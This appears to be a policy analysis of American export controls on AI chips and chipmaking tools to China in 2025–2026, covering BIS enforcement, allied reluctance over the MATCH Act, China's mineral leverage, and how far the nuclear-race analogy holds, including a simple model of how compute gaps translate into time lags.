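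Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, but it has stopped selling H200s. These figures don't show the cost of the controls, because while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of the chips it can't sell to China to other buyers, and because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

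ASML's Chinese business grew after the Netherlands tightened its restrictions in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024 because Chinese companies were buying up the DUV machines they could still get. ASML expects China's share of its total sales to fall from 29.1 per cent in 2025 to about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). Stockpiling may explain part of that fall too. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC already have enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

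A larger cost could come from the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing its machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion a year. That is most of what ASML expects to earn in China, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines.

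The companies argue that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps them ahead, and that Chinese customers who can buy Western products have less reason to develop their own. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein in the Hindustan Times. ASML was selling far more to China for much of that time, yet its customers also turned to local suppliers. Fear of future bans was probably one of their reasons, which partly supports the companies' argument.

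Supporters of tighter controls can reply that the machines whose sales fund Western research also make the chips that Washington wants to deny China. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, and SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's Ascend chips. Also, lost revenue harms research only if the companies can't replace it elsewhere or choose to cut research rather than profits.

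China's dependence on ASML is useful to Washington mainly if Washington is prepared to exploit it. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would get fewer working chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. But Washington could carry out that threat only once. A lithography specialist writing under a pseudonym told the Hindustan Times that after a cutoff, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

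Companies have lobbied hard to avoid these costs. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Congress dropped the act from that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. The campaign blocked a new control but left the existing ones in place. Trump loosened those that December by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

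### What Washington traded away

BIS's affiliates rule is the clearest example of a control that Washington gave up in bargaining. The Entity List names organisations, so a listed company can sometimes buy through an unlisted subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed organisations. For example, the rule covered a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another.

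The affiliates rule lasted six weeks. In October 2025 China widened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and reached a truce. The United States suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

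In November 2026 each side extended its part of the bargain by about two months:

| Government | Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Export controls on 16 American organisations | About 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | 27 January 2027 |

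In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS gave no policy reason for extending the suspension. The suspended rule will return automatically in January unless the government suspends it again.

This concession matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese company, listed or not. The suspension mainly helps subsidiaries of listed companies buy less advanced tools, parts and materials, which may need a licence only because of who the buyer is. The rule was also only weeks old when Washington suspended it, so the truce left this part of the controls about where it was in the summer of 2025.

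The remote-access rule of November 2026 strained the truce. BIS announced it days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Both governments promised to draw up an action plan for steadier relations.

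Although Trump did not withdraw the rule, China did not carry out its threat. Five days after the summit, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggested in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China held back because it sees the new restrictions as the work of a divided administration and wants to keep Trump on its side so that he will stop more of them.

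The bargaining continues. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires.

### Why BIS struggles to enforce the rules

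BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left the Commerce Department in 18 months, including experts on semiconductors.

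The Atlantic also found that BIS agents had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The department called the assignments temporary and cited threats against him. Guard duty took up only about 2 per cent of the agents, so the loss of experienced staff probably did more damage.

BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of 91.5 per cent, which implies a current budget of about $235 million. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request includes 290 more agents and would raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to over 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, about three-quarters more than BIS has now. The proposed increases are a sign that the government is not tiring of the controls, but BIS will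 need time to recruit and train investigators who can follow a shipment through several front companies.

Export-control penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. A few cases dominate the total, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. A $95 million penalty against the chip-design software company Cadence made up nearly nine-tenths of the $108 million that BIS imposed without going to court.

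Indictments and arrests, which better indicate how many people BIS is pursuing, rose from 112 to 162. BIS also checked 1,840 shipments or buyers in 73 countries during the 2025 fiscal year, but made only 54 of those checks before the goods left. By the time an inspector makes a later check, the chips may be gone.

US officials disagreed over whether to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and more agents would not have settled the dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, the State Department and the Pentagon had all wanted to restrict the company, but that only Commerce could do it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* relays an account from people familiar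 with the discussions. They said officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because he feared worsening trade tensions with China. Commerce denied one part of their account, that Bessent and Lutnick had a confrontation in the White House Situation Room.

Trump defended Lutnick by saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China, according to wallstreet-online. If that was the reason for the delay, it was partly bargaining. The administration held back from a step that might have upset Beijing, even though Beijing had not openly asked for anything in return.

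The Treasury and the National Security Council then led work on the remote-access rule, and Commerce took the unusual step of noting in the announcement that those two bodies had drafted it. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, about a year after officials first asked for this. A trade expert told The Atlantic that the wording might still let the company obtain many types of AI chip. The department's inspector general has begun to review how BIS oversees advanced chips.

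### How far the allies will go

The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 and restricted exports of the company's best DUV machines in 2023. ASML can still sell many older DUV models to China and maintain the machines already there. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Neither country broadly bars its citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, as the United States does.

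South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but has largely left it to the United States to restrict sales to China. American rules apply directly to SK Hynix and Samsung because their factories use American technology. After the November rule, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

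The controls also depend on the other countries that chips pass through. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed, but they say the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. They can act against a company that lies to Singapore's customs officers, but not against one that only breaks an American rule.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to agree to comparable restrictions, which could be extended by 90 days. If talks failed, Commerce would have to apply American restrictions to the allied companies' equipment. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one at the end of August.

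The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach into its affairs unacceptable and says it would rather judge exports case by case. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", according to Zhang. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

Congress has softened the part about servicing. ASML would need an American licence to maintain restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban, according to Eastland. How much this helps ASML depends on how officials treat its applications. An earlier Senate version also used licences but required officials to refuse them, which would have amounted to a ban.

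Washington has more power over its allies' companies now than it had in CoCom, where it could not add an item to the control list unless every member agreed. But it still needs allied governments to help enforce the controls. American officials can threaten ASML with penalties, but Dutch officials are better placed to notice if spare parts or engineers reach a restricted factory anyway. A government that resents the rule may put less effort into looking for violations.

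### Beijing's lever

China can retaliate because other countries need materials whose supply it dominates. It accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of natural graphite and 36 per cent of mined antimony, according to American government estimates for 2025 cited by The Straits Times. It is also the leading producer of germanium, which, like gallium, is used in chips, satellites and military equipment.

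In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened those restrictions in October. China has suspended only part of these measures. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to American military users, as Global Times notes in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

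The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over the American economy. It wanted Western machines much more than the West needed Soviet goods. Moscow could spy, smuggle and build its own factories, but it could not halt American production by withholding a metal. China's own export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, in part by suspending the affiliates rule.

China's leverage over minerals has limits similar to those of Groves's control of uranium. His 97 per cent was a share of current output, as is China's 99 per cent of gallium. Other countries have ores that contain gallium and could extract it, though new plants take time to build. Each Chinese ban gives them a stronger reason to invest in those plants, so China may gain more from threatening to withhold minerals than from withholding them for years. Suspending the bans for two months at a time maintains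 that threat.

China's proposal of October 2026 to control technology exports has a different effect. Most of its 40 additions concern AI, including chip design, memory and training data. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model met any one of these tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
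- It ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure.

By ChinaTalk's count in October, no released Chinese model met the first test, but four met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. The licence requirement would cover model weights as well as private code but exempt technology that is already public. Companies must register exports of all 40 technologies even while the proposal is a draft.

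These controls would give Beijing less leverage over Washington than minerals do. Some American companies build products on Chinese open models, but strong American models are also available. Beijing seems more concerned with keeping technology at home. It had already reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Under the proposal, such a deal would need an export licence.

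### Why the rules tightened again

Mounting costs do not appear to be steadily wearing down American support for the controls. BIS tightened them in November 2026, during a trade truce and just before a summit, despite the risk of Chinese retaliation. In the last three quarters of 2025, it had granted only 16 new licences for sales to companies on the Entity List.

Congress has moved in the same direction. Bills that had stalled for more than a year gained support after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. In early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to add the MATCH Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the three measures were not yet law.

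The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. If it took effect in January 2027, the minimum period would end in mid-2028. Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, which would be late 2028 at the earliest, so the act might not block those sales.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad. Nvidia and other companies called tracking untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia later announced that it would require foreign customers that rent out AI chips to install software that can report where the chips are.

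A company's interest in the Chinese market can outlast a scandal, and the president who allowed the tighter rules also helped Huang get his job back. Controls that Congress writes into law would be harder to trade away than BIS rules, which the government can suspend with a notice of a few pages. But Congress can't make Commerce put a particular company on the Entity List promptly, or make a Dutch inspector look for violations of American rules.

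## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for the method, because both times the United States withheld a scarce physical input from a rival that was going to learn most of the science anyway. It holds less well for the goal. The Soviet Union had to build a first bomb only once, and that task got no harder over time, whereas China has to match AI models that improve every few months. Quantum computing is closer to the bomb, because a machine that can break today's encryption is a fixed goal. But no single part of a quantum computer is as hard to replace as an EUV machine.

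### Is a chip like a bomb, uranium or a centrifuge?

People mean different things when they compare AI with nuclear technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares chips with finished weapons. In January 2026, as Trump moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Amodei said that selling them was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

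The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compare AI chips with the raw material for nuclear bombs. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article presenting their 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy", says the United States should "treat AI chips more like uranium" by keeping tight records of where chips go, building limits into what the best ones can do, and letting federal agencies shut down smuggling routes.

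*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the most exact version of the comparison. It likens a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because a chip processes data and does not end up in the product. One centrifuge enriches very little uranium and one chip does very little of a large training run, so a country's capacity depends on how many it has. The paper also notes that chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

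In the nuclear comparison, chips play the role of centrifuges. Kemp thinks that controls can no longer keep basic centrifuges from most states, which suggests that controls on chips might fail too. But chips are far harder to make. A small team mastered the centrifuge in little more than a year, while China has spent years on EUV lithography without yet making chips with it commercially.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects all of these comparisons. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, according to *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* in Tom's Hardware. This is a good answer to Amodei, because bombs, unlike GPUs, have no consumer use. It is a weaker answer to Sastry and colleagues, because a few kilograms of natural uranium can't destroy a city either, and the American rules mostly don't restrict gaming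 cards.

Huang also says that China already has the computing power and chips it needs for major AI development, according to NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip*. But Chinese buyers are paying several times the foreign price for smuggled servers, which they would not do if China had enough. Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Huang sells chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers. TechSpot reports that Huang has himself likened the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project.

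### What the critics object to

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest published case against the analogy. It argues that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. It also argues that governments cannot reliably keep any of AI's inputs from others, and that a slightly better model is only slightly more valuable, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

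Some of this criticism is aimed at a proposed treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the October 2022 chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime and proposes building on them with an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with international safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, countries would register advanced chips and track them from owner to owner.

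The present controls resemble Groves's uranium purchases much more than the NPT. The NPT depends on states agreeing to limits, while neither the chip controls nor the purchases need the rival's consent. China seems unlikely to sign a comparable treaty any time soon. The peace researcher Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. One of them argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared interest in limiting AI.

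Other critics think that Americans have misunderstood the Manhattan Project. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025) argues that the bomb came out of decades of open, publicly funded science, and that America attracted physicists whom the Nazis had driven away. On this view, a country can lose a technology race by discouraging foreign scientists, even if it lets its rival have few chips.

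Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is very likely true, but controls that fail to stop China could still slow it down, as happened with the Soviet bomb.

Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because working out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself informative. That is a sensible defence of studying the history. It doesn't justify expecting the same result, which depends on how alike the cases are in particular respects:

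| | Soviet bomb | AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the input | Friendly countries mined 97% of uranium in 1945, but others had ore | A few companies design and make the best chips, and one sells EUV machines | Several designs, each needing different parts |
| How long the input stays useful | Ore keeps indefinitely | A few years at the frontier | Many years |
| Who leads development | Governments | Private companies | Companies and universities, with heavy state funding in China |
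| Civilian trade at stake | Little | A great deal | Little, but spread over many countries |
| How knowledge spreads | Spies and some official publication | Open research, downloadable models, distillation | Mostly open research |
| Rival's economy | Much smaller than America's and wrecked by war | The world's second largest | The world's second largest |

### AI has a better chokepoint but a stronger rival

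Plutonium and enriched uranium are both made from ordinary uranium, and the industrial process is the hard part for a bomb-builder. The same is true of chips, which start as sand. AI Frontiers overlooks this similarity when it contrasts chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which it calls minerals of limited availability. The comparison fails on raw uranium, which the Soviet Union found in the mountains of East Germany once it looked hard enough. China can't find EUV machines that way because they have to be built, so the United States holds a better chokepoint now than Groves did with uranium.

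Chips also go out of date, whereas a ton of uranium that Moscow hid in 1945 was just as useful in 1949. The H100 was Nvidia's best chip in 2022, but the B200 has more than twice its total processing performance. A Chinese company that stockpiles smuggled chips has to keep replacing them to stay near the frontier, so better enforcement can still do some good even if it comes late.

The comparison fails for trained AI models, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, while plutonium is as hard to make the second time as the first. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in how bad its worst outcomes could be, but considers how fast AI spreads the key difference. Washington can restrict the chips used to train a model, but it can't recall the model once someone has released it.

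Private companies lead the development of AI and quantum computing, which makes the controls harder to run. The American government owned its bomb programme and did not have to persuade a manufacturer to give up sales. It also knew how far the programme had got. Today, as Gordin notes, companies keep much of the relevant work secret, so officials may not know how close their own country's laboratories are to an important advance, let alone China's.

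Much more trade is also at stake now than when Groves bought up uranium, which upset few customers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, puts the chip controls' cost to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't explain the figure. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's ability to sell scarce chips to other buyers, but the cost is clearly larger than in the 1940s. Williams thinks the Cold War comparison fits in that two powers again dominate the contest, but fails because decades of trade have tied their economies together.

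China is also better than the Soviet Union at using what it gets. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds the efforts against the two countries "strikingly similar" but expects the present one to work less well. It argues that the Soviets fell behind mainly because their economy could not absorb and spread the technology they obtained, while Chinese companies take in foreign technology and improve on it. It cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was assessing his own programme, so the true contribution may have been smaller. If central planning caused much of that lead, equally strict controls would produce a shorter one over China. But China's advantage over the Soviet Union is smaller where its engineers need a machine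 that took ASML decades to develop than where they can improve a design.

### Quantum parts are harder to deny, but the goal is fixed

Helium-3 is the closest thing in quantum computing to uranium, but China has its own source, and neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines don't need the gas. Groves would have had a much smaller chance of slowing the Soviet bomb if a bomb could have worked without uranium or plutonium.

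The Chinese state also plays a larger part in quantum computing than in AI. Williams writes that Hefei, the home of USTC, began steering city money into high-tech manufacturing in 2008. The city now runs twelve government-backed venture funds and has become a centre for quantum computing and electric vehicles. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's public science and technology funding in 2022. Such funding makes a programme less sensitive to cost, as Stalin's support did for the bomb, and makes American limits on private investment less effective. But Williams warns that falling property and tax revenue threatens this funding.

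Quantum controls cost the countries that apply them little in lost sales, because hardly anyone buys quantum computers yet. They resemble the uranium purchases in this respect, but they can't keep as much secret. Google and USTC published their error-correction results in scientific journals, whereas the Soviets needed a spy, Klaus Fuchs, to find out how the American bomb worked. The size of China's economy matters less in quantum computing than in AI, because a quantum laboratory needs a few refrigerators rather than a million chips.

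A country either has a quantum computer that can break codes or it doesn't, as with a first bomb. But governments can make that computer much less valuable by changing their encryption before it arrives, whereas Truman had no equivalent way to make a Soviet bomb useless. A three-year delay to a Chinese quantum computer could therefore be worth more than the same delay to the Soviet bomb, if governments finish replacing the old encryption in that time.

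### A first bomb stands still, but the AI frontier moves

The Soviet Union needed 150 tons of uranium to start its plutonium reactor, no matter how much uranium the United States had. Once the Soviets had tested a bomb, American progress could not undo that achievement.

A company trying to match the best AI model needs more computing power each year. If the computing power used for frontier models grows fivefold a year, a cluster that is just large enough today will have a fifth of the necessary power in one year and a twenty-fifth in two.

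The formula for turning a gap in computing power into a lag follows from this. Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's computing power grows each year, and suppose a follower always has 1/*k* as much. The follower is now where the leader was *L* years ago. Since then the leader's computing power has grown by a factor of *g* multiplied by itself *L* times, and that must equal the gap between them:

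*g*^*L* = *k*, so *L* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With fivefold growth and a tenfold gap, the lag is:

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

Better algorithms shorten it. Suppose they triple what everyone can do with the same chips each year, and the follower learns of them at once. The leader's effective computing power then grows by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year:

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.9 years

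The lag is shorter because by the time the follower reaches the leader's old level of raw computing power, it has better methods than the leader had at that level.

The formula also shows that tighter controls lengthen the lag only modestly. Halving the follower's computing power adds about five months at fivefold growth and about three at fifteenfold growth, whatever the gap was before. To add a full year at fifteenfold growth, the United States would have to cut the follower's computing power to a fifteenth of what it was.

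These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. The following examples all start from the tenfold gap and fifteenfold growth, then change one thing:

| Change | Calculation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 10 ÷ ln 15 | 0.9 |
| The follower has a twentieth of the computing power | ln 20 ÷ ln 15 | 1.1 |
| The follower learns of better algorithms a year late | ln 30 ÷ ln 15 | 1.3 |
| The leader's and follower's chips only double in total power each year | ln 10 ÷ ln 6 | 1.3 |
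| The follower adds no chips for a year | ln 50 ÷ ln 15 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the lag would keep growing by about seven months a year as long as the follower added no chips. A follower whose supply grows more slowly than the leader's therefore keeps falling further behind, even if it buys more chips every year. This could happen to China if Huawei's output grows more slowly than Nvidia's.

The formula can also overstate the lag, as it did for Chinese models, because a follower can distil a stronger model or put more of its chips into a single training run.

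AI does have fixed thresholds for particular abilities. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw is useful to an attacker even when better models exist. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today will need about 37 in three years. Kemp argued that countries became more capable of building centrifuges while the task stayed the same. In AI, the task also requires less computing power each year, so denial can keep a given ability from a determined rival only for a short time.

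Once the Soviet Union had built its first bomb, the United States could no longer delay it. In AI, the United States can fail for a year, as it did when large numbers of chips were reaching China, and still widen the gap later. But it has to keep enforcing the controls for as long as it wants China to lag.

### Would automated AI research be a threshold?

A lag of a few months matters much more if AI progress suddenly speeds up. The most widely discussed way this could happen is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. The TIME article says this could give the first nation to achieve it "an expanding lead" in attack and defence.

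In a passage Lockwood quotes from the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the point "may be only 1–2 years away", or between early 2027 and early 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in about the same time, meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and work without a break. He accepts that the trend behind this forecast may not continue.

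The lag formula shows why such a threshold would matter. Take the tenfold gap and fifteenfold growth again. Suppose that on reaching the threshold the leader starts to progress twice as fast, so that its effective computing power grows by 15 × 15 = 225 times a year. The follower needs another 0.85 years at the old pace to get there. In that time the leader grows by:

225^0.85 ≈ 100

The gap has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. If the leader had tripled its speed, the gap would be a thousandfold. Once the follower crosses the threshold, it speeds up too but is still 0.85 years behind, and the leader can now do far more in that time. For supporters of the controls, this is the strongest reason to care about a delay of only a few months.

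The calculation assumes that automated researchers would speed up progress a great deal, but nobody knows whether they would. The Cairo Review essay cites critics who doubt that more AI researchers would be enough for rapid progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, the leader may hardly speed up at all. But the number of chips would then matter more, so this is a better argument against a runaway lead than against export controls.

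It also assumes that the leader keeps its new methods secret. Hatz summarises a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects that important ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. If a spy stole the automated researcher itself, a follower could cross the threshold in a day. The follower would still have fewer chips to run it on, so the theft would stop the gap from growing but would not close it.

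It is also unclear whether anyone would recognise the threshold in AI, whereas the Trinity test left no doubt that the atomic bomb worked. "AI that builds the next AI" could mean a system that writes most of the code, one that chooses the experiments, or one that needs no people at all. If these arrive one after another, each may speed up progress a little, and no single month would be decisive. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

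The United States might not be able to use a lead in AI undisturbed, because rivals could try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that sees another nearing superintelligence to threaten the other's data centres with sabotage. They hope this threat will deter everyone from trying to build it, much as the fear of retaliation deterred nuclear attack, and call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Cairo Review essay warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to attacks on data centres, or lead Beijing to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. A narrow lead has dangers too, since in one model that Hatz describes, competition is especially risky when the competitors are closely matched.

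America's nuclear monopoly shows how hard it is to use a lead. For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, whose power nobody doubted. In 1946 it offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. An AI lead might be worth more because AI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor, but the lead would also be much shorter. AI Frontiers says export controls provide time but leave open what to do with it. If the lead lasted less than a year, a government would need to decide that before it began.
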